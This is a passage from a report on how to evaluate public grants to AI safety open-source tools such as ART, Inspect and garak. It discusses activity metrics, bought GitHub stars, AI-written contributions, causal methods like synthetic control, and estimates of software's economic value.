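These dates don't establish that the end of DARPA's money caused the halt. The ten months of releases could have been DARPA-funded work that took time to finish, or IBM could have paid for them and later moved its staff to something else. Researchers' interest was also shifting from image classifiers to language models. An evaluator could narrow this down by downloading the repository's history and working out who made half of the commits each year and who employed them. If the main contributors from 2023 were still contributing in early 2025, IBM probably kept paying them.

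People kept using ART, which had 27,716 downloads in the 30 days before the June 2026 count. The final version made up 63% of the latest quarter's downloads. This use makes a flaw listed in releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* more serious. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affects every version up to 1.20.1. An attacker can hide harmful code in a model file, and the part of ART that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning on clusters of computers, may run that code when it loads the file. The cause is one command that lacks a safety setting. Fixing it might take a few minutes, but somebody has to do it and publish a release, which may not happen if funders don't pay for maintenance.

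Automatic health ratings of the same repository can conflict. Six months after the last push to ART, OpenTrain rated it "recently updated" and found no obvious maintenance risks. Beam's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* labelled it "dying" and listed zero contributors, which can't be right for a library with more than sixty releases. Beam bases half of its score on "velocity", which was zero. A velocity of zero, like the maintenance score of 0 for the package `six`, could mean either that the library is finished or that its maintainers have left.

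### When the same number can mean opposite things

A rise in new issues may mean that a tool has gained users, that its latest version is full of bugs, or that old problems keep coming back because nobody fixes them. Inspect Evals was gaining users and heading for a backlog at the same time. Arcadia Impact reported that the project's numbers of users and contributors were growing steadily, which increased the maintenance work just as the budget shrank.

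A rule change can move the counts without any change in the community. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026 because it had more than 120 and could no longer keep them all reliable and compatible in one package. Authors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. According to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), by September 2026 the project accepted pull requests only from people it had approved in advance and asked everyone else to report problems as issues.

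Both changes should reduce Inspect Evals' contributors and pull requests, and the second should increase its issues. The project may have made it easier to share a test, but an evaluator who looked only at a chart of contributors might conclude that the community collapsed in May 2026. To count the same activity as before, the evaluator would have to include the people who wrote registered tests in other repositories.

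### AI-written issues and code

Nesbitt argues that most CHAOSS measures used to work because every event took a person some time. Writing an issue took perhaps ten minutes, and a pull request an afternoon. AI agents have removed most of that work for the sender, but not for the maintainer who has to check the result. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, gives the same reason for its policy on AI-written submissions. It adds that these submissions can look like the work of a careful person, so maintainers feel obliged to give detailed feedback.

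Nesbitt goes through the measures and explains how each one can now mislead:

| What the chart shows | Older reading | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller share of pull requests merged | The project has become less welcoming | Maintainers are rejecting poor AI-written code |
| Slower responses to issues | Maintainers are losing interest | They do the same work, but 200 issues arrive each month instead of 20 |
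| First responses within seconds | Maintainers are very attentive | An AI program posts the first reply |
| Many new contributors | The project is reaching new people | One person is running several agents |
| An absence factor of 1 | One busy maintainer | The maintainer left, and automation still merges changes under that name |

Nesbitt argues from examples and doesn't measure how often each case occurs. The last row is the most worrying for a funder. In its simplest version, which Nesbitt calls a "ghost maintainer" in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, the last human commit is years old and issues go unanswered, but nobody has archived the repository, so filters for dead projects miss the project. Automated commits make it even harder to spot.

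CHAOSS has a measure for separating bots from people, but it depends on accounts that declare themselves as bots or behave like them, so it would catch Dependabot but miss an agent that uses a person's account at plausible hours. The problem appears on a small scale in Inspect's record, where ecosyste.ms counts only Dependabot's 33 pull requests as coming from bots, even though another came from an account called CodeBeaverAI, whose name suggests an AI coding tool.

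Some projects have rules on AI use that make their activity easier to measure. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents, but requires a person to review and test the code before submitting it, and requires contributors to write their own replies to human reviewers. The project also runs an automated AI check on each pull request and promises to label AI comments, so an evaluator can exclude them when calculating response times. Other projects are stricter with newcomers. Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, will close pull requests from new contributors if they are mostly written by AI, according to rules quoted by a participant in the *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* discussion. Such a rule lowers the share of newcomers' work that a project accepts, but it may be good for the project.

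Nesbitt expects surveys of maintainers to hold up better because they ask people directly. For a single safety tool, an evaluator can also read fifty recent issues and pull requests and count how many describe a real need and how many got a considered answer from a person. This takes about a day and would catch most of the cases in the table.

### Bought stars

GitHub stars, which users give to projects to bookmark or recommend them, are even easier to fake than pull requests because each one takes only a click. A search for "buy GitHub stars" finds about a dozen sellers, often with a minimum order of 50. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for bought stars across all public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, including 326 million stars.

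Their program, StarScout, searches for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, takes at most one other action there on the same day, and then does nothing else. The other is a group of accounts that star the same repositories around the same time. StarScout flags a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories if each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The researchers adapted this second search from a method Facebook used to find fake likes.

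The two searches found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Many of these repositories were probably innocent, since fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that met two further conditions:

- in at least one month, the repository received more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these made up more than half of that month's stars;
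- suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all its stars.

This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

Nobody has a complete list of fake stars, so the researchers tested StarScout indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. They also found that 90% of the repositories it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. This is good evidence that StarScout mostly finds suspicious activity, but it doesn't prove that any particular project bought stars, so the researchers mostly avoid naming projects.

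Suspected fakes never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but at the peak, in July 2024, almost 17% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign. Most of the deleted repositories with such campaigns seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of the roughly 580 examined that were still online, 17% were AI projects, the largest group apart from spam. Many of these AI projects were repositories for academic papers or start-up products, and AI safety tools compete for attention in the same field.

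Packages linked to suspected fake-star campaigns were not widely used. Of the 738 published packages, 70% had no other packages depending on them, although the median package had 380 stars. The fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

Funders shouldn't reward stars, because a safety tool with 100 of them could double its count by placing two small orders for more. An evaluator who still uses stars can catch most crude purchases by charting new stars by month and looking for a spike that no release or news story explains. Even stars that weren't bought are a poor guide to health. ART's count rose by about a fifth, from 5,002 in about March 2025 to 6,028 in June 2026, while its releases stopped.

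## Separating the effect of a grant from growth that would have happened anyway

ART gained stars while its releases stopped, so something other than work on the toolbox was raising the count. Tools for testing AI were attracting more attention overall. One of them is garak, a free program from the chip company NVIDIA that searches language models for weaknesses. Ecosyste.ms listed 874 stars for garak in May 2024 and 4,420 in May 2025. If a government had given garak a grant in the summer of 2024, an evaluator could have credited the grant with the entire fivefold rise.

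The number of dependents also tends to rise without funding. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year, so a library used by the same share of new packages as before would have gained dependents anyway.

### Selection bias

Funders often choose projects that are already doing well. If they chose projects at random, growth across the whole field would be fairly easy to subtract.

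Suppose a funder is choosing between tools F and U (both invented), which each have 10,000 downloads a month. F's downloads doubled in the past year and U's grew by 10%. The funder picks F. A year later F has 24,000 downloads a month and U has 11,000, a gap of 13,000. But if F would have doubled again without the grant, it would have reached 20,000. The grant added only 4,000, and the other 9,000 is selection bias:

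**funded − unfunded = effect of the grant + gap that would have existed without it**

Comparing F with its own past doesn't help either, since that gives an effect of 14,000.

Selection can also make a grant look less effective than it was. A maintenance fund may choose a project because its maintainers are exhausted and about to leave. If activity then stays level when it would otherwise have collapsed, the grant has worked, even though a chart of activity would show no change.

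### Difference-in-differences

Economists often deal with this problem by comparing changes instead of levels:

**effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)**

For F and U this gives 14,000 − 1,000 = 13,000, which is still far too high because F was already growing faster than U. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both tools would have changed by the same amount without the grant.

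A better comparison would be a third tool, V, which had also been doubling every year and went from 3,000 downloads to 6,000. The formula now gives 14,000 − 3,000 = 11,000, which is wrong again, because V is smaller and doubling adds fewer downloads to it. Only ratios give the right answer. F grew 2.4-fold and V grew 2-fold, so F ended up with 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2 times the downloads it would have had without the grant. That is 24,000 instead of 20,000, or 4,000 extra downloads. Analysts usually get the same result by taking logarithms before subtracting. The choice between amounts and ratios can matter more than any other in an evaluation of fast-growing software, and an evaluator should make it before seeing the results.

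The method also assumes that projects do not change their behaviour before the money arrives, for example by putting off work until a contract starts, and that a grant to one project does not affect the projects in the comparison group. An evaluator can check whether trends were parallel before the grant, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes a mixture of several projects has the right trend when no single project does. The table shows quarterly commits for an invented funded project and two unfunded ones, X and Y.

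| Quarter | Funded project | X | Y | ¾ of X + ¼ of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 40 | 100 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| 4 (after the grant) | 90 | 40 | 140 | 65 |

The analyst first collects unfunded projects, called the donor pool, and then computes the weighted combination of them that most closely follows the funded project before the grant. In the basic method, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Here, weights of ¾ and ¼ fit perfectly. Applying the same weights to the fourth quarter gives an estimate of 65 commits without the grant. The funded project had 90, so the estimated effect is 90 − 65 = 25 commits.

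With only three quarters of data before the grant and a large donor pool, a computer could find a mixture that matches the funded tool's growth by chance, then diverges from the growth the tool would have had without the grant. A long record before the grant makes this less likely.

The basic method handles one funded project at a time, but a later version, generalised synthetic control, can handle several whose grants began on different dates. It first identifies patterns that the unfunded projects share, such as a slump every summer. It then uses each funded project's history before the grant to estimate how strongly that project follows each pattern. Finally, it extends the patterns forward to predict what the project would have done without the money.

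### The Sovereign Tech Fund study

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) uses generalised synthetic control to estimate the effect of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. The study covers 12 code repositories from 4 of the fund's 187 projects: five from PyPI, three from the Ruby registry RubyGems, three from the programming language Fortran, and one from curl, a program for transferring data. These projects were in the fund's pilot round, so they have the longest record since funding began. Their contracts covered different kinds of work, such as resolving 122 known bugs at curl and adding mainly new features at PyPI.

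To find comparable projects, Domenech Burin started with a dataset of a million open-source projects that many others depend on. A statistical model then estimated how likely each one was to receive funding, given six variables:

- the number of repositories that depend on its packages;
- the number of packages that depend on them;
- stars;
- forks;
- the average rank of its packages within their registry, based on downloads and dependents;
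- whether a private company owns it.

The study used propensity score matching to pair each funded package with an unfunded one that had almost the same estimated probability of being funded. This produced a donor pool of 62 repositories. The average gap between the funded and unfunded groups across the six variables fell from 0.47 to 0.12 standard deviations, although the gap in stars widened slightly. None of the six variables measures growth, so the second step, which uses quarterly activity, has to account for it.

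The model gives its estimates as logarithms. The estimate for commits is 0.8912, and the conversion to a percentage is

**(e^0.8912 − 1) × 100 = (2.438 − 1) × 100 = 143.8%**

Funded repositories therefore had about 2.4 times as many commits as the model predicted for them without funding.

| Measure | Log estimate | Change | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.89 | +144% | 0.0064 | +30% to +360% |
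| Merged change requests | 1.01 | +176% | 0.0397 | +5% to +620% |
| New change requests | 0.87 | +138% | 0.0380 | +5% to +440% |
| New issues | 1.25 | +249% | 0.0001 | +90% to +550% |
| Closed issues | 0.82 | +127% | 0.1559 | −30% to +600% |
| Contributors | 0.03 | +3% | 0.9346 | −50% to +100% |
| Releases | −0.65 | −48% | 0.0585 | −70% to +2% |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the funding had no effect. The approximate ranges in the last column are derived from the estimates and p-values, assuming normally distributed errors.

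Domenech Burin counts the first four results as significant and concludes that the money got existing developers to do more, without bringing in new contributors or speeding up work on the backlog.

### How much the study shows

The effects on commits and change requests are probably positive, but their size is very uncertain. A funder who quotes "+176%" for merged changes should add that the true figure could be 5%. Domenech Burin advises treating the percentages as indicating the direction of the effects rather than their precise size.

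The study doesn't establish that the number of contributors or the work on the backlog stayed the same. The estimated effect on contributors is close to zero, but the data are also consistent with their number having halved or doubled. The estimated increase in closed issues, 127%, is nearly as large as the one for new change requests, and it fell short of statistical significance only because it was noisier.

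Releases fell by almost half compared with the prediction, with a p-value of 0.0585, just missing the usual 5% threshold. This result meets the 10% threshold used in the study's table, but the table doesn't mark it as significant. The discussion refers to a consistent direction of effects "across all metrics", which isn't right if releases fell. The fall may be harmless, for example if teams put more changes into fewer releases. It also may not be real, because the model fitted releases poorly before the funding began.

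Another problem is that the study reports 54 quarters of data before the funding, starting in 2015. The fund started in 2022, and there are only 32 quarters from the start of 2015 to the end of 2022. Fifty-four quarters would take the data back to 2009, so either the starting date or the number of quarters must be wrong. This matters because the method relies on a long record. The code and data are public, so someone could settle this quickly.

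The author works as a data scientist at the agency that runs the fund. This gave the study access to the contracts, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis. The paper includes unflattering results, which counts in its favour. It would be useful to rerun the analysis leaving out one project at a time, because the 12 repositories come from only four grants and a burst of work at PyPI could affect five of the repositories at once.

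Matching also can't remove every kind of selection. To get a contract, a project needs people with time for the work and a plan for doing it. Two libraries may have the same number of dependents and similar commit histories, but if only one has maintainers who just listed improvements and asked for money, that library might have become more active even without the funding.

Finally, the study measures all seven outcomes within the funded projects. The fund paid developers to write code, so the increase in commits shows little more than that they delivered the work. The study doesn't measure whether software that depends on these projects became more secure or whether users noticed any improvement. It also can't detect whether the developers took the extra time from other open-source projects, which would make the gain to open source as a whole smaller than the gain to the funded repositories.

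### Funding and security practices

DFRLab's *O$$ Security*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined whether open-source projects with funding follow better security practices. The researchers studied the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI and the 1,000 most popular on npm. They used one program to find signs of funding, such as GitHub sponsorship or support from Tidelift, and OpenSSF Scorecard to rate security practices from 0 to 10.

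Python packages with support from Tidelift, Open Collective (a fundraising platform) or GitHub sponsorship of the whole organisation outscored unfunded packages by about a point or more. On npm, some kinds of funding made no visible difference. Packages with several sources of funding tended to score higher in both registries.

DFRLab's study found a correlation at one point in time, and DFRLab acknowledges that well-run projects may be better at attracting money. Part of the correlation also arises because Tidelift requires the projects it pays to have a security policy, and Scorecard gives points for a file with that name. Osborne and colleagues cite the study as evidence that funding has a positive impact, but the study can't establish that.

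Data over time would help. DFRLab describes a Tidelift report that followed 26 projects for 20 months. Their Scorecard ratings rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed level or fell. But Tidelift was paying the 26 projects' maintainers specifically to improve their ratings, so the comparison is better evidence about paying for higher ratings than about funding in general. Both studies measure whether projects follow a list of good practices, and neither shows that funded packages had fewer serious flaws.

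### What sponsorship does to developers

Researchers have studied donations to individual developers more closely than government grants. The strongest study, *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), used records of about 100,000 GitHub users to examine the launch of GitHub Sponsors in May 2019.

They first compared developers who signed up to receive donations with developers who didn't. To make the groups more alike, they estimated each person's probability of signing up, p, from their activity in late 2018. They gave developers who signed up a weight of 1/p and the others a weight of 1/(1 − p), so that people who resembled the other group counted for more. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. Afterwards, those who signed up created 54% more repositories than the comparison group.

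This figure is probably too high. Conti and colleagues couldn't see when each developer signed up, so they treated everyone who had signed up by June 2022 as affected from May 2019. A developer whose project took off in 2020 had a good reason to sign up in 2021. The growth then led to the sign-up, but the method counts that growth as an effect of the programme. Similar trends before 2019 don't rule this out.

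The study's second comparison is more convincing because it includes only developers who had signed up. After receiving their first donation, developers created 16% fewer repositories by the study's calculation (its log estimate of −0.15 converts to about 14%) and opened fewer issues, but their commits didn't change significantly. GitHub had doubled donations to early members for a year, up to $5,000, and activity didn't fall further after the doubling ended.

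Conti and colleagues suspect that payment made developers enjoy starting new projects less. Developers who received donations for a popular project may also have felt they should concentrate on it. Medappa, Tunc and Li, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found a pattern that fits this second explanation. Sponsored developers reviewed more of other people's code but didn't submit more of their own, and they asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A funder who wants reliable maintenance may want developers to shift from new projects to existing ones.

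Weaker studies report small or short-lived effects. Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *How to Not Get Rich*, identified 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations and found no clear evidence that donations changed how active a project was. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found a short-term rise in commits after sponsorship but no gain in the longer trend.

These results apply best to small gifts that come without assigned tasks. A volunteer who receives $20 a month from strangers is in a very different position from a team with a contract worth €50,000 or more, or from the salaried government engineers who wrote Inspect.

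### Finding comparisons for safety tools

Domenech Burin's matching method would work badly for most safety tools. Two of its six variables measure dependents, and a third, the average rank, is partly based on them. Inspect's recorded count of dependents was zero, so many unfunded packages would look similar to it, but few would be useful comparisons.

The problem also affects tools from private companies. In May 2024 Ecosyste.ms listed 856 monthly downloads and one dependent package for garak, and about 1,040 downloads and no dependents for PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for attacking AI systems. A model that relied on those numbers would have classified both tools as hobby projects, although they come from two of the world's largest companies.

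An evaluator would do better to match safety tools on what they do, how old they are, how many people contributed to them, and how many papers used them before the grant. But this leaves very few candidates. There may be only a handful of serious frameworks for evaluating language models, and it is hard to build a good synthetic control from a donor pool of four or five.

Many safety tools also lack a history without public money. Government staff wrote Inspect, so it has no pre-funding period to fit a model to. ART has about eight quarters of history before its DARPA contract, which is short, but an evaluator could at least check whether it grew faster after the contract than similar libraries did.

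For a single tool, comparing its parts with each other may be more informative. DARPA funded the work behind some of ART's attacks and defences, and IBM funded others from its own budget. They all come in the same package and benefit from the same publicity. If researchers used the DARPA-funded parts about as often as the others, this would suggest that the money bought useful additions, but it wouldn't show whether IBM would have written them anyway.

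Even finding unfunded projects for comparison is difficult. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) explains that one-time donations drop out of a developer's public sponsor count after the payment goes through. A project that looks unfunded may therefore have received money the year before. If enough of the comparison projects had outside support, the estimated effect of a grant would be too small.

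### Rejected finalists

Projects that nearly won a grant are often the best comparison. They wanted money, had a plan and convinced the funder they were serious, so they resemble the winners in ways that stars and dependents don't measure. Domenech Burin considered them the most suitable donor pool for evaluating the Sovereign Tech Fund but couldn't use them, because the applicants hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data.

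Comparing winners with losing finalists can still overstate the grant's effect. If the judges were good at predicting success, the winners would have done better even without the grant. When the judges gave numerical scores, an evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing only projects just above and just below the cut-off, though having fewer projects makes the estimate less precise.

Some rejected projects will find money elsewhere, but comparing them with funded projects can still be valid. If a foundation funds projects whenever the government rejects them, the government's grant adds less, and the comparison correctly shows this. However, the result does not measure the effect of having funding at all.

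### Lotteries and staggered starts

A lottery removes selection bias. The funder rejects the weak applications, accepts any that are clearly outstanding, and draws lots among the rest. The winners and losers are then alike on average, even in ways nobody can measure. The comparison applies only to the applicants in the draw, but these borderline projects are the ones a funder needs to know about when deciding whether to expand its budget.

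The main difficulty is finding enough projects to compare. Suppose that growth in use, measured in natural logarithms, varies between projects with a standard deviation of 1 (an invented but plausible figure for young software). To have an 80% chance of detecting that a grant doubled use, the funder would need about 33 projects that won grants and 33 that applied but didn't. To have the same chance of detecting a 50% increase, it would need about 96 of each.

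Germany's Prototype Fund, a general open-source programme, supported 293 projects over 12 rounds, according to Osborne and colleagues. An evaluation found that about 60% of them continued development after the funding ended, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have continued without a grant. A lottery among the fund's borderline applicants could have answered that. There are probably too few good safety tools for one government to run such a lottery, although several funders could pool their applicants.

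DFRLab calls randomised trials the most desirable method but found one impractical for its own study, partly because many open-source projects have no obvious person to pay. Grant applications identify a recipient, so holding a lottery among applicants is much easier than funding projects chosen from a registry.

A staggered start may be easier to accept, because every approved project eventually gets the money. For example, the funder approves 20 projects and draws lots to decide which 10 start this year and which 10 start next year. The second group serves as the comparison until it receives its money, so this design can measure only effects that appear within the delay. Projects that know a grant is coming may also postpone work, which would make the grant's effect look larger than it is.

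Simple difference-in-differences analyses compare newly funded projects with ones that already have funding. If the effect of a grant grows over time, the earlier projects are still gaining from theirs, and subtracting that growth makes the later grants look less effective than they are. Conti and colleagues avoided this by comparing sponsored developers only with those who never received a donation. When every project eventually receives a grant, the evaluator should compare funded projects only with those still waiting for one.

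A framework that starts a year late may miss a whole generation of AI models. This is a good reason to keep the delay short, even though the evaluator will then learn less about lasting effects.

### Private tools as a comparison

In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 5,149 stars for garak and 1,287 commits by 28 people. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the company's AI Red Team and outside contributors developed the PyRIT toolkit. An evaluator could use both tools to estimate how quickly interest in red-teaming grew without government support.

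But garak and PyRIT are well funded. If ART had grown at the same rate as garak while DARPA was paying, that would suggest DARPA's money worked about as well as NVIDIA's, not that it had no effect. To estimate the effect of having funding at all, the evaluator needs to compare ART with tools whose developers had none.

The tools being compared also have to serve the same market. ART's stars have grown much more slowly than garak's did a year earlier, but comparing them would mostly measure how researchers' interest has shifted from image classifiers to language models.

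### When public money replaces private effort

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, developed its own evaluation platform, *Vivaria*. It now says it is winding down work on new features and recommends Inspect for new projects. Apollo Research also gave up its own framework in favour of Inspect. In both cases, a tool funded by the British government replaced work that private organisations had been doing themselves.

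When public spending displaces private work, economists call it crowding out and usually count it against the spending, but here it may be part of the benefit. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists duplicated effort among the main reasons for switching. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests whenever a partner used a different framework. The disadvantages were smaller, as it expected to wait longer for new features, have less say over the design, and spend perhaps weeks moving its existing tests.

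The gain from displaced effort depends on what the engineers do instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, Inspect allowed five organisations to stop maintaining their own frameworks, each of which had occupied one engineer. If those engineers now write new tests for dangerous behaviour, the public money has bought Inspect plus the work of five engineers. If the organisations cut the posts, the money has mostly saved their donors the salaries. An evaluator can find out by asking each organisation what its engineer did next.

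Public money can also attract private effort. METR told the UK AI Security Institute that it actively contributes code to Inspect, and Apollo Research announced that it would help improve how the framework handles configuration and data types. When the institute's contract for the Inspect Evals collection shrank, private donors covered part of the gap, so some of the work might have gone ahead without the government's money.

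There is no similar sign that Inspect displaced garak or PyRIT. NVIDIA was still releasing new versions of garak in September 2025, 16 months after Inspect came out. This is unsurprising because garak and PyRIT specialise in attacks, while Inspect is a general framework for evaluations. A government that funded a new attack scanner would get a lower return, because two free ones already exist and the value without its funding would therefore be high.

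Displacement also breaks the assumption that a grant doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose a funded framework goes from 100 commits a quarter to 200, while a rival goes from 80 to 40 because its developers have switched to the funded one. Without the grant, neither framework's commit rate would have changed. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 100 − (−40) = 140 commits a quarter, but the funded framework gained only 100, and the two frameworks together gained only 60. Using Vivaria as the comparison for Inspect would cause this error, even though the two tools have similar purposes. An evaluator should leave out any project whose developers moved to the funded tool, and separately estimate how much work that project lost.

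## Putting a money value on use

After estimating how much use a grant caused, an evaluator has to convert that use into pounds or dollars to calculate the return. Free software has no price, so evaluators can instead estimate what it would cost to write the software again, or what its users would have spent without it. They can also look for a link between open-source activity and the size of the whole economy, without examining individual users.

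### Replacement cost

Estimates of replacement cost usually start from the number of lines of code. A common method is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. A later version, COCOMO II, estimates the work as

**person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^E × M**

The exponent E is usually a little above 1, because large programs take more coordination. M adjusts for things like the team's skill and how reliable the software has to be. For an average project, E is about 1.10 and M is 1.

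An average library of 20,000 lines would take 2.94 × 20^1.10, or about 79, person-months to write. At £12,000 per person-month, replacing it would cost about £950,000. A library of 40,000 lines would take about 170 person-months, slightly more than twice as many.

Estimating replacement cost requires only the code, so an evaluator can do it for any public tool in an afternoon. But the formula doesn't include the number of users, so a library that nobody installs can have the same replacement cost as one that thirty governments rely on. If a public team works at average speed and cost, the replacement cost will be close to what the government paid, and the return will be near 1 whatever happens to the tool afterwards. A team that writes 40,000 lines will also seem to have created more than twice the value of a team that does the same job in 20,000.

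COCOMO also leaves out maintenance, as Osborne and colleagues point out. A maintainer who spends a year fixing bugs without making the program longer adds nothing to its estimated replacement cost.

### The Harvard estimates

The best-known valuation of open source comes from three researchers at Harvard Business School, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The abstract of their working paper, which Willison (2025) quotes, puts the "supply-side value" of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion and its "demand-side value" at $8.8 trillion. The first figure is the cost of writing all the packages once. The second is the cost if every firm that uses a package had to write its own copy:

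**supply-side value = Σ cᵢ**

**demand-side value = Σ cᵢ × nᵢ**

Here cᵢ is the cost of writing package i once, and nᵢ is the number of firms that use it. The costs come from COCOMO II (Whitacre, 2024, *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*). According to The Decoder, the data on use come from a census of the open-source code inside companies' products and a record of the code on their websites.

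The second figure, $8.8 trillion, is about 2,120 times the first. Both use the same writing costs, so the ratio is the average number of firms that use a package, weighted by the cost of writing it. The $8.8 trillion therefore shows that firms reuse open-source code on a huge scale. It would be a good measure of their savings only if each firm would otherwise have written all of that code itself.

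Firms plainly wouldn't have spent as much on rewriting free packages as the estimate assumes. They spent about $3.4 trillion on software worldwide in 2020, and the estimate would add two and a half times that amount. The paper's third headline result, that firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software without open source, comes from adding the estimate to the $3.4 trillion and dividing the total by $3.4 trillion.

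Whitacre objects that if open source disappeared, companies would sell replacements and most firms would buy them. An appendix to the Harvard paper estimates this case, assuming that one firm rebuilds each package and charges for it. The total comes to $177 million, which would raise spending on software by about 0.005%.

Whitacre is right that buying is a more realistic alternative than thousands of separate rewrites. But $177 million is probably too low, because it is about 4% of the $4.15 billion needed to write the packages once. No company would rebuild them unless it earned $177 million every year for more than two decades. The two estimates in the paper differ by a factor of about 50,000, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what firms would do without open source.

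For a single tool, an evaluator can ask the users. The saving for each adopter is the cost of the cheapest option it would otherwise have had:

**avoided cost = lowest of (building a tool, buying one, using another free one, doing without)**

The cost of doing without a tool is what the adopter would have lost without it. If an organisation would have dropped its tests rather than spend six months building a framework, it evidently valued the framework at less than six months' work.

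### What €1 billion of company investment bought

In European policy debates, the usual figure is a return of €65 to €95 for each euro invested, which comes from a study for the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021) reports that companies in the EU invested around €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, with a positive economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion.

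The study itself, by Blind, Böhm and colleagues (2021), *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware*, uses regressions that relate GDP to the number of commits and contributors on GitHub. The Commission's summary says that 10% more contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% to the EU's GDP each year. In 2018 that GDP was about €16 trillion, including the United Kingdom, so the predicted gain is

**0.004 × €16 trillion = €64 billion, up to 0.006 × €16 trillion = €96 billion**

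This almost exactly matches the widely quoted range of €65 to 95 billion. TechRadar likewise reported that a 10% increase in contributions could add almost €100 billion a year. The range therefore seems to be the predicted effect of increasing Europe's contributions by a tenth, whereas the €1 billion is the cost of the contributions that companies already made, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a return. If an extra tenth cost about €100 million, the same regression would imply a return of 650 to 950 times the cost, which is hard to believe.

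A more likely explanation is that the regressions partly measure the reverse effect. Rich countries with large technology industries employ more programmers, some of whom contribute to open source. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but GDP has so many causes that they probably don't eliminate it.

The €1 billion is also an estimate, and it probably comes from labour costs. TechRadar reports that the EU had at least 260,000 contributors in 2018, who produced as much code as 16,000 full-time developers. Dividing €1 billion by 16,000 gives €62,500, a plausible annual cost for a developer. A separate chapter on costs by Blind and colleagues converts commits into years of work. This kind of conversion may miss time spent on discussions, reviews and abandoned code. If the real cost were three times as high, the supposed return would fall by two-thirds.

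Companies report much smaller returns. A Linux Foundation survey found average benefits of two to five times the cost of contributing, and its model estimated a return of six times the cost, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Reports that Open Source Delivers Better ROI*. These figures leave out gains to everyone else, so they should be lower than a return for the whole economy. They also rely on contributors' accounts of their own decisions, in a survey by an organisation that promotes open source.

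A government that has paid for one evaluation library can't use any of these ratios to estimate its return, because they are averages over software that includes operating systems and web servers used by millions of people. Multiplying a £1 million grant by 65 would give £65 million whether the library had 30 adopters or none.

### Fifty contributors for each funded one

*Benchmarking the Impact of the Next Generation Internet Initiative* (Valayer, 2024), a Gartner Consulting study for the Commission, reports a "1:50 multiplier effect" for the Next Generation Internet programme. This means that for each person the programme funded, about 50 others contributed code, tests or bug reports to the funded projects.

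The study extrapolated from a survey of 291 projects to a total of 80,000 contributors. To get the number of funded people, it used an estimate from the Commission of 1.5 grantees per project. Osborne and colleagues, who traced this assumption to a brief note in the study, call the calculation "pragmatically simple". With about 1,000 projects, it was probably something like

**80,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.5) ≈ 53**

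If projects had three grantees on average, the same survey would give a ratio of 1:27.

A total of 80,000 contributors also means an average of 80 per project, far more than is typical. Of the projects surveyed, 24% had no outside community, 40% had one with fewer than 10 people, and 15% had one with more than 50. Even if every small community had 9 people and every medium-sized one had 50, the most these categories allow, the large ones would need about 440 people each to bring the total to 80,000. Most of the multiplier must therefore come from a small number of big projects.

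Big projects are the most likely to have had their contributors before the grant. If one developer in an established project with 500 contributors receives €20,000, the calculation attributes all 500 to the grant. The survey had no question about how many people joined because of the money, so the ratio can't show any effect of the funding.

Valayer gives a margin of error of 5% at 95% confidence, which is about right for a percentage based on 291 out of 1,000 projects, such as the share with an active community. It doesn't apply to the total of 80,000, because including or missing a few very large projects could change that total a lot. The margin is also valid only if the projects that didn't answer resemble those that did, and maintainers of abandoned projects have little reason to fill in a survey. Someone who contributed to four of the projects could also count as four people.

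Even with an accurate ratio, an evaluator would have to estimate how many contributors the grant attracted, and then what their work was worth, before using the ratio in the return formula.

NGI's own page, *Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development*, presents the 1:50 ratio and the €95 billion figure as examples of multipliers in practice, but warns that oversimplified multipliers might create misleading incentives. The 1:50 ratio illustrates this danger well, because a fund manager could best improve it by giving small grants to single developers in enormous projects, where the money would probably matter least.

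### A library with 30 adopters

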